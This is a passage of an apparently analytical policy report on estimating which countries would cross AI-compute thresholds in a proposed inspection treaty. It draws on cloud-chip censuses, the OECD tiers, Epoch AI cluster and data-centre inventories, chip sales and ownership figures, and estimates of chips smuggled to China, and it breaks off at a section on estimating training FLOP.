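An estimator with time to check one more provider should check Oracle before another small European one, because Oracle could change the count more. Neither census covered it. The researchers chose global providers by market share, but a provider with a small share can still have sites in many countries. Oracle has 3 to 4% of the market but 46 cloud regions, compared with 39 for Google and 32 for Amazon, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). Some of Oracle's regions may have no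 AI chips, and many are surely in countries already on the list.

### The OECD's automated version

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has turned the census into a regular data series, using the method set out in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports the results of applying this method to the 2023 data. Thirteen OECD members had training chips for hire, and another four had only chips for running models. The remaining members, more than half of the total, had no AI chips for hire from the six providers.

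The newer version uses software to query the providers' systems directly instead of having people read the menus by hand. It also counts availability zones, each of which is one or more data centers within a cloud region. Zones suit an inspection agreement better than regions because a rule about single clusters applies to a building or a small group of buildings, and a region may contain several such groups.

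The OECD grades chips in four tiers and gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A100, H100 and B200; AMD MI300X; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia V100, A10, A30 and L4 |
| 3 | Run models | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

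Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually takes much less computation than the original training run. The tiers also cover chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 2023 census left them out, although Google's chips probably make up a large share of the world's AI computing power.

These tiers do not rank chips by computing power, as H100-equivalents do. Nvidia's specification sheets list the A30 at up to 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the A40 at about 150 trillion, yet the A30 is in Tier 2 and the A40 in Tier 1. The A40 has twice the memory, which may be the reason. A country whose only AI chips were A40s would therefore have training hardware by the OECD's definition, while a country with only the same number of A30s would not, despite having slightly more computing power.

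The software covers seven providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Until it does, a country where only Huawei rents out AI chips would be on the Oxford list but not on the OECD's. The two lists may therefore differ only because they cover different providers.

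The OECD's main indicator is the share of a country's zones in each tier. This measure is poorly suited to an inspection list, because a country with a single zone scores 100% if a customer can rent one A100 server there. An estimator should instead check whether each country has any zone in Tiers 1 to 3.

Comparing zone counts is no better, because providers divide their sites differently. Google has 118 zones in its 39 regions, about three in each, while Oracle has 56 in 46. The *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2026) provides zone counts for nine providers by country and year from 2006 to 2025. These show when each provider arrived in a country, which helps to date a list, but a zone can operate for years before it has any AI chips.

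### What a menu entry proves

If the possession threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, a region exceeds it with its third server, because providers usually install H100s in servers of eight. A company that rents H100s to the public needs enough of them to serve several customers at once. Three servers would be a very small stock for that purpose, so a region with H100s for rent has almost certainly passed the threshold.

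The inference is weaker for older chips. At Nvidia's stated 16-bit speeds (312 trillion operations a second for the A100 and 125 trillion for the V100), exceeding 16 H100-equivalents takes 51 A100s or 127 V100s. But 41 of the 32-gigabyte V100s are enough to exceed the draft's memory limit. If the agreement counts V100s as AI chips, most regions that offer them probably cross the threshold as well.

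A possession trigger applies to AI chips whether or not they are training chips, so an estimate for a threshold of 16 should start from the 33 countries with any AI chips for hire rather than the 24 with training hardware.

Even for a training-run trigger, the division holds only at some thresholds. Sixty-four V100s at half their peak speed would take about 29 days to complete 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to need prior approval under the draft, but about eight years to reach 10^24. The V100 is therefore a practical training chip at the lower threshold, but not at the higher one unless a developer has a thousand of them. A menu also doesn't show whether any customer has trained a model on the chips, so an estimator can use it only to identify where a run of a given size might be possible.

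A region's entry on a cloud provider's menu is almost no evidence that the region has 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a region with 24 H100s looks the same to a customer as one with 50,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their interviewees for the numbers, but none would or could supply any, because providers treat them as highly confidential. The interviewees did say that quantities vary a great deal, that some regions have very few chips, and that American regions probably have more of any given type than regions elsewhere. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) also warns against treating a cloud region as a large cluster.

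An estimator can narrow the gap a little by renting chips to establish a lower bound. Renting 17 H100s at the same time in one region shows that the region holds at least 17. The method becomes prohibitively expensive long before 10,000 chips, and providers limit how many a new customer can rent.

### Chips that are not for hire

A country's absence from these lists is only weak evidence that it would fall below a threshold, wherever the threshold is set. The six providers had no AI chips for hire in Finland in October 2023, yet Finland hosted LUMI, a European research supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. The six providers also had no AI chips in Russia or Iran. Both countries are under Western sanctions, so this reflects where those companies do business more than what Russia and Iran have.

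Private clusters are a larger omission, as China illustrates. The 2023 census found no H800s for hire in any country. DeepSeek later reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, which is about what 2,000 chips would provide in two months. One of the interviewees expected chips that reached China through unofficial channels to go into private clusters too, since a public cloud that openly offered them could lose Nvidia as a supplier. A state or company with something to hide would not offer its chips on a public cloud, so the method is least reliable for the cases an inspector would most want to examine.

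Smaller providers matter most in countries that the large ones have passed over. The Decoder reports that Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans five data centers with support from Nvidia and Google. Even after all five open, a new count of the same nine providers could still show AI chips for hire in only one African country, South Africa.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely, covering data centers, supercomputers and government clouds in every country outside the United States, and found 775 projects in 123 countries. That is far too high as a count of countries with AI clusters, because many of the projects were only plans when the search ended in 2024 and many have no connection with AI. The list is more useful for checking which countries the cloud-region count might be missing.

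Governments could supply the missing quantities. Norway already requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note. Their census found one cloud region and no AI chips in Norway, but only such a register could show whether other companies there had any.

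## Counting states from inventories of clusters and data centers

The 2023 cloud census found no AI chips in Norway, but Epoch AI's table of clusters lists up to 16,384 H100s at Hønefoss from April 2024. NexGen Cloud owns the chips and rents them out, but the census did not cover this provider. Epoch marks the entry as likely rather than confirmed and notes that the chips may not all be in one place.

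Epoch's table is an inventory, a list of individual clusters or data centers with the country and estimated size of each. Unlike cloud menus, an inventory gives quantities and can include sites that don't rent out compute. But researchers can only list sites that have left some public trace.

### How researchers find clusters and what they record

Epoch's table is based on *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues. They searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names from the articles. They added systems from the Top500, a ranking that supercomputer owners join voluntarily, and from papers in which developers report the hardware they trained a model on. Then they looked up each cluster by hand.

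These are the fields that matter most for a list of states, as Epoch AI defines them:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Country | Where the hardware physically stands |
| Status | Existing (more than 80% of the chips usable), planned or decommissioned |
| Certainty | Confirmed, likely or unlikely to exist roughly as described |
| Single cluster? | Whether the chips share one campus and a fast network |
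| H100-equivalents | Peak computing power in the fastest number format the chips support |
| First operational date | The earliest confirmed date, often a few months late |
| Builds upon / superseded by | Links between the phases of one project |
| Possible duplicate | A chance above 20% that another entry describes the same hardware |

Some entries have no host state. The European Union plans five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, but had not chosen the sites when Epoch added the entries.

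Epoch AI's dataset excludes small clusters. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest cluster at the time, or at least 1,000 H100-equivalents if they were built after 2024. A country with no listed clusters could therefore still cross a threshold of 16 or 100 H100-equivalents.

### Coverage and country shares

Pilz and his colleagues estimate that their data covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. They based this on finding that the clusters in their data contained about 10% of the relevant chips produced in 2023 and 2024, and about 15% of the chips that the largest companies held at the start of 2025. The data include about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and probably cover governments better than companies because governments publish more.

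The American share of about 75% came from clusters equivalent to 850,000 H100s, and the Chinese share of about 15% came from clusters equivalent to 110,000. The European Union had the equivalent of 50,000. The true totals were probably five to ten times higher, because the data cover so little of the world's capacity.

The size of the American lead depends on the number format. In 16-bit operations, the American systems had almost five times the computing power of the Chinese ones, but in H100-equivalents they had nearly eight times as much. A chip with no faster 8-bit mode counts for half as much in H100-equivalents as in a 16-bit comparison, and China probably had more such chips. A Chinese cluster near a threshold could therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the format the treaty specifies.

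Because coverage is so low, one large new entry can noticeably change countries' shares. China's share appeared to reach about 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers are unsure whether it really rose or whether missing data made it look that way. They trust the 2025 shares more because they could check them against other sources.

Individual entries matter more than shares for listing the states that cross a threshold. One confirmed cluster of 12,000 H100s puts its host state above a threshold of 10,000, even if the inventory misses everything else in the country. The inventory therefore gives a minimum number of states above the threshold. The states it misses are likely to be those with a few medium-sized private clusters and no reason to publicise them.

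Epoch publishes its Chinese entries without names and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, a policy it adopted after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. The policy also covers Hong Kong (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, *GPU Clusters*). It doesn't affect whether China is on the list, since China would cross any single-cluster threshold in the range that proposals discuss. But it does affect estimates of how many Chinese sites inspectors would visit. A rounded figure of 10,000 could mean anything from 9,500 to almost 15,000, so an outsider can't tell whether that site exceeds a limit of 10,000.

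### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI has replaced *GPU Clusters*, which is now out of date, with a database of AI data centers. Researchers start with news reports and company statements, then use satellite images and local permits to work out what is on each site.

Satellite images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch then converts cooling capacity into IT power, the electricity available to the computers, and divides that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

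The method can produce large errors when researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. It now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. Amazon's standard buildings remain difficult to estimate because they have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

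Epoch AI estimates that the new database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. That is far more than the old one covered, but Epoch counts only 99 sites in the new database, compared with over 500 clusters in the old one. Most of the 99 sites are in the United States. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to improve the geographical balance, and the database includes at least two in Malaysia, one of them with 473 megawatts of IT power. It still provides little information about sites below 100 megawatts. The new database is therefore suitable for high thresholds, while the old one is still useful for thresholds of a few thousand chips if its dates are taken into account.

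No public source lists every data center, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Companies choose which locations to disclose, and outside researchers piece together the rest.

### The Tsinghua inventory

Xie and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing instead listed data centers of every kind and then worked out which ones were for AI. They compiled 9,946 data centers from almost 15,000 web pages by operators, governments, utilities and others. They identified 451 possible AI sites, but found direct evidence for only 181, such as a statement that the building contained AI hardware.

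They did not assume that the remaining sites had no AI chips, since most operators don't disclose them. They trained a statistical model on the sites with direct evidence to learn which physical features, such as power capacity, power per server rack, and liquid cooling, tend to accompany AI. They turned the model's results into simple rules and tested each rule on companies not used to train the model. Suppose that 2% of those companies' data centers have direct evidence of AI, but 10% of the ones a rule selects do. Such evidence is then five times as common among the selected sites, which is a reason to trust the rule.

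The researchers gave borderline sites a weight between 0 and 1. They slightly varied the evidence 5,000 times and recorded how often each site still ended up in the AI group. A 100-megawatt site that did so in 60% of the trials adds 60 megawatts to its country's total.

Such weights are better suited to estimating national totals than to listing states. A country with three borderline sites, each with a weight of 0.3, counts as having 0.9 AI data centers but may have three or none. Xie and colleagues also warn that the weights are not fully calibrated probabilities. An estimator would do better to make two lists, one of countries with a confirmed site and another that adds every country with a borderline site.

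The world had 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, according to the inventory. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, with the most in Texas, Virginia and Tennessee. China and South Korea together used about 13% of the electricity.

The 13.8 gigawatts cannot all have been for AI chips, because the world's entire stock of AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, at least a year later and after very rapid growth. One reason for the discrepancy is that the inventory includes mixed-use data centers and weights them by the strength of the evidence that they are used for AI, not by the share of their electricity that AI uses.

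### Why the American shares differ

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured computing power in March 2025, and the Tsinghua researchers measured electrical capacity in 2024. A country with newer, more efficient chips has a larger share of computing power than of electrical capacity.

This could explain the whole gap. With a 75% share, the United States had three times as much computing power as all other countries combined. With 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts, it had twice as much electrical capacity. These figures can both be true if American sites did 1.5 times as much computing per watt. An H100 does about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as an A100, so the difference could be simply that the United States had more H100s and other countries had more A100s.

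The two samples also differ, because searches for famous clusters find the huge American ones, while a survey of all data centers also includes smaller sites in other countries that are only partly used for AI. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from this without a list of the sites that appear in only one inventory. The United States would cross any threshold under either measure.

### Research clusters and the smaller states

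Small states are more likely to appear in lists of publicly funded research clusters. Universities and national computing centers publish what they own because researchers have to apply to use it. *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026) lists about 80 of these clusters, found through web searches with some help from AI models. Finland, Switzerland, Italy and Germany have unusually high public computing power for the size of their economies, each because of one big machine. Raffel warns that the list may have gaps, but it mostly overlaps with Epoch's.

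The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, with data up to 1 October 2026, gives chip counts for many of the same machines:

| Country or territory | Research cluster | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Alps | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 |
| Spain | MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III | 2,800 GH200 | 2,800 |
| Taiwan | Nano4 | 1,760 H200 | 1,800 |
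| Sweden | Arrhenius | 1,528 GH200 | 1,500 |
| Singapore | ASPIRE 2A+ | 320 H100 | 320 |
| Australia | Gadi | 16 A100 | 5 |

The GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip about as fast as an H100. At a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, one national research cluster is usually enough to put a state on the list, though Gadi's A100s alone would not be enough. At a threshold of 10,000, Alps is the only cluster in this table that would qualify.

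The index also covers commercial clusters, including clusters in four countries that an estimate based on the 2023 cloud census would have missed, because the census recorded no cloud regions there. Armenia has had 6,144 Nvidia B200 chips in operation since August 2026, and Iceland and Portugal each have thousands of the newer GB300. Denmark has 1,528 H100s in a cluster owned mostly by the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

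The index counts only recent generations of Nvidia chips, so it leaves out Finland's LUMI, which uses AMD chips. It also lists no clusters in mainland China. Its charts group chips by owner or operator, so an estimator has to divide some companies' chips among host states. Datasection, for instance, was installing 5,080 chips in Japan and had announced others for Sydney and Bangkok.

Lists of government projects can help identify other countries that might have clusters. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 government-backed projects, 59% of which involve infrastructure. That category includes programmes that only help researchers get access to computing, so an infrastructure project on the list doesn't prove that the country has a cluster.

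Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) separates chips that are running, being installed and announced. For Nvidia's newest systems, the GB200 and GB300, it counted about 100,000 chips in operation in July 2026, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so only 5% were running.

A cluster's listed status can also change quickly, or even move backwards. The July edition described a French cluster of 13,800 chips belonging to the AI company Mistral as going live. By October, the index listed it as still being installed because nobody had confirmed that it was operating. Over the same months, the entry for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, changed from about 110,000 chips being installed to 550,000 in operation. The October figure comes from a post by Elon Musk, whose company owns the site.

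### How the United Arab Emirates came second in the world

TRG Datacenters, a Texas data center company, ranked countries by AI computing power in *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), using 746 entries from Epoch's table. The United States came first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and China seventh with 400,000. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the ranking in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025). A graphic by Voronoi (2025) presented the numbers as computing power that each country already had.

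These totals are impossible, because the figure for the Emirates alone is well above the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that the whole world had in January 2026. The ranking also lists about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to be as powerful as 120 H100s, while Epoch estimates that a GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch's table shows where the 23 million came from. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi, dated 2030, accounts for about 20 million. Two earlier phases of the same project, planned for 2026 and 2029, add about 2.8 million, and a planned Microsoft cluster adds 55,000. The ranking had counted plans as if they were working hardware, and it did the same for the next four countries:

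| Country | Total in the ranking | Planned entries in Epoch's table | Date of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 23.0 million | 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 2027 |

If a treaty allowed inspections in any country with a national total above 1 million H100-equivalents, inspectors going by the ranking would visit the United States and these five countries but not China. Data on systems operating in March 2025, scaled up for missing clusters, give totals of about 4 to 9 million for the United States and about 0.6 to 1.1 million for China. Based on these totals, inspectors would visit the United States, possibly China, and no other country.

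An estimator can avoid this error by checking five things in each entry:

1. **Status.** Keep only existing systems. This alone removes nearly all of the Emirates' 23 million.
2. **Certainty.** Drop entries marked unlikely. About 20 million of the American total came from a rumour about a future Meta campus, which Epoch itself considered unlikely.
3. **Date.** Find out whether a planned system actually opened. An upgrade to MareNostrum 5 was due in the first half of 2026, but the State of AI index found no confirmation and still lists it as announced.
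4. **Duplicates.** Look for two descriptions of the same hardware. Epoch has an entry for an unnamed cluster of 100,000 chips in the Middle East and suspects that it is one Microsoft operates for the Emirati company G42.
5. **Project phases.** Use the latest working phase and drop the ones it replaced. The original Colossus, another of Musk's sites in Memphis, appears once with 100,000 chips and again with 200,000. The larger entry includes the smaller, so adding them would invent 100,000 chips.

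Epoch's "Include in Standard Analysis" filter accounts for status, certainty and known duplicates. It still leaves in both Colossus entries and decommissioned systems, so the estimator has to remove those separately.

Even as a forecast for 2030, 23 million H100-equivalents would be too high. The 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus includes the 1-gigawatt project, which includes a 200-megawatt first phase, so the ranking counted some capacity three times. Epoch's figure of 20 million for the full campus is a very rough guess based on the campus's power capacity and the likely efficiency of chips in 2030. At the efficiency of Colossus 2 in late 2026, 5 gigawatts would support about 6 million.

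If possession triggers inspection, the status check needs adjusting, because Epoch counts a system as existing only when most of its chips are usable, while a state possesses chips from the day they arrive. The State of AI index listed 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s, as being installed at the Abu Dhabi project in October 2026. Those already delivered would count toward the threshold even if they had not been switched on.

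## Checking the maps against chip sales, ownership and smuggling

Researchers can also estimate how many AI chips the makers have sold. Sales figures include chips in buildings that no inventory lists, so they give an idea of how many chips the cloud menus and inventories miss, though not where those chips are.

### From revenue to a world total

Makers rarely publish the number of AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates it for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts with the revenue in their earnings reports and divides it among their chip models. If a company earned $7 billion from a model that costs $35,000, it sold 200,000 of them. If each is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, they add 460,000 H100-equivalents to the total. Any error in the assumed price or mix of models produces a corresponding error in the estimate.

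Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses this method to estimate that chipmakers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The total of 15 million reported in January 2026 probably covered sales only up to the previous autumn. The 20 million figure is the better starting point for a possession trigger, while the estimates of chips in operation suit a training-run trigger, because training requires installed chips.

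Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total stock to about 32 million by mid-2026.

The count leaves out chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI thinks there are few of these compared with Google's and Amazon's. It also leaves out old chips, since Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Old chips hardly affect the world total, but they could change which states cross a low threshold, because 13 economies in the 2023 cloud census had nothing newer for hire than the V100, a chip from 2017.

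### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI calculates from company disclosures and analysts' estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Together they held about 14 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

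Everyone else owned the remaining 24%, or almost 5 million H100-equivalents. This group includes smaller cloud companies, governments and universities, whose clusters are often the ones that would put a small state on the list.

The leading developers use many chips that they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

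| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the easiest to check, because the company disclosed its data center capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

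The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. An estimator who looked only for famous AI developers' sites would therefore probably miss at least as much computing power as they found.

The same chips can appear in both sets of figures. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which count toward Amazon as owner and Anthropic as user. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This changed the chips' user, but their host state is still the United States.

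### Chips with a known owner but no known location

Epoch AI's inventory of data centers covered about 46% of the world's computing capacity in December 2026. If that central estimate is right, at least half of the capacity was at sites it didn't list. Coverage had risen from about 27% in July 2026, when the inventory had just over 60 sites, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Liang also gives those sites a total of 12 million H100-equivalents. If that were 27% of the world's capacity, the world total would be 44 million, well above the 32 million that sales suggest, so the 12 million probably includes buildings still under construction.

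Comparing the inventory with the ownership data gives a range for how much computing power has a known owner but an unknown location. The five American companies own 71% of the world's computing power and the inventory covers 46%, so if every chip in the inventory belonged to them, they would have another 25% at unlisted sites. The true share must be higher, because the inventory also includes sites owned by SpaceX and Chinese companies. It can't exceed 54%, which is everything the inventory misses.

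That range equals 5 to 11 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because the ownership shares are a year older than the inventory and because Epoch's interval for its coverage runs from 30 to 79%. At 79%, the lower limit of the range would fall to zero.

Customs records help narrow down which countries have the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are close to the 75% and 15% in the 2025 survey of the largest clusters, although the two studies used entirely different evidence. Most of the chips at unlisted sites are therefore probably in the United States, where they can't change the list of states that would cross the thresholds.

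The 72% that landed in the United States and the 71% that five American companies own only partly overlap, because those companies have data centers on several continents and many other companies keep chips in the United States.

Only 18% went to all other countries. That share of the 20 million H100-equivalents would be 3.6 million, enough for 360 clusters of 10,000. Customs records can't show whether the chips are in clusters of that size. They record where a server entered a country, but it may have since left.

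### Chips diverted to China

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It covers only hardware that entered China, not chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

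Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, though the share could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

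The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. The median was 700,000, and the range was wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch gave the first method more weight, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second method's. Averaging the two sets of simulated results raises the median because both methods allow a small chance of a very large total, and such a result from either one pulls the average up.

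Two cases account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the first method's estimate. Neither allegation had been proved in court when Epoch published, and the estimate would fall considerably if either turned out to be wrong.

CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the three:

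| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips. Epoch's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were new models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch based part of its market model on the same CNAS work.

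*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares more than 450,000 smuggled chips to the contents of one or two leading AI supercomputers. If the smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate were instead spread across clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, they would fill 66 sites. Smuggling could therefore add a lot to inspectors' work in China, even though China would cross the inspection threshold without it.

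### What Malaysia's trade records show

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going, so goods that pass through a third country can appear differently in the two sets of records.

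In the largest smuggling case Epoch covers, hardware worth $2.5 billion at the manufacturer's price was equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, or roughly $18,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese buyers declared resale prices, which can be twice as high, the gap would equal about 90,000. Both figures assume that all the servers contained AI chips.

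This $3.2 billion gap is less than a third of Malaysia's GPU imports from January 2024 to April 2025. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports $4.9 billion of imports in 2024 and $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025, based on Taiwanese trade data. More chips may have left by other routes, but Malaysia also has the 473-megawatt site in Epoch's inventory. The country would cross a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents even if smuggling were several times larger than the trade gap.

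According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Import records might overstate the company's holdings by about 50,000 chips, but even 86,000 is a very large stock.

Individual servers also sometimes turn up in a different country from the one they were shipped to. At the end of November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

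### China's own chips and legal imports

Even without smuggling, China would have a large stock, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, judging from Epoch AI's statement that the alleged smuggling cases amount to about a quarter of that number. Adding the smuggling estimate of 660,000 gives almost 1.9 million, or 9% of the world total, close to the 10% in the customs data.

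About 220,000 of the legal H100-equivalents were H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. China paid almost $18 billion for them. The H20 is slow but has 96 gigabytes of memory, so it matters whether a threshold measures computing power or memory. It takes about 107 H20s to match the computing power of 16 H100s, but only 14 to exceed the memory limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

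Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues and Nvidia's share is 60%, Nvidia would sell about 20 million in 2026, so Huawei would produce fewer than 800,000.

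Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its target of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000, or about ten times an inspection threshold of 10,000.

### Which states the missing chips could add

The United States and China would both stay on the list at the single-cluster thresholds that proposals discuss, even if these figures were wrong by any plausible amount. China might have been below a national limit of 1 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, but its legally imported and domestically made chips were enough to pass it by the end of that year. Smuggled chips could make the difference for China only at a higher national limit, such as 2 million, and only until its stock of other chips passed that too.

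The uncertain cases are mostly middle-sized states. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand faced tighter American restrictions on AI chips in November 2026 because Chinese firms had been using the region to get around earlier ones. The restrictions don't prove that Indonesia or Thailand has a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 2023 cloud census found only V100s for hire in both countries, but one private data hall of newer chips could put either country above that threshold without being listed by a cloud provider. Estimators should look for such halls in states with large server imports and few listed sites, then check whether the chips stayed in the country.

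Some states might hold chips only briefly. Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers on its way between two other Asian countries, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At $31,000 per H100, that would be about 390 chips, far above a limit of 16. Scher and colleagues' draft treats chips that are physically together as a cluster, so read literally, it could make a state inspectable because of a shipment passing through. Drafters could avoid this by exempting declared shipments for a fixed number of days.

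Any count of the states that would cross a low threshold is a minimum. One percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a cluster of 1,000 in each of the 193 UN member states. Nobody can estimate world sales to within 1%, so the accounts can't rule out a cluster of 17 H100-equivalents in any country.

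## Counting states by large training runs

The models that developers have already trained are the best evidence of which states would cross a training-run trigger. Chip counts can't show this. Few developers of the largest models publish how many FLOP they used in training, so outsiders have to estimate the number.

### How to estimate the FLOP of a finished model

If a developer discloses the size of the model and the amount of training data, the estimate takes one line:

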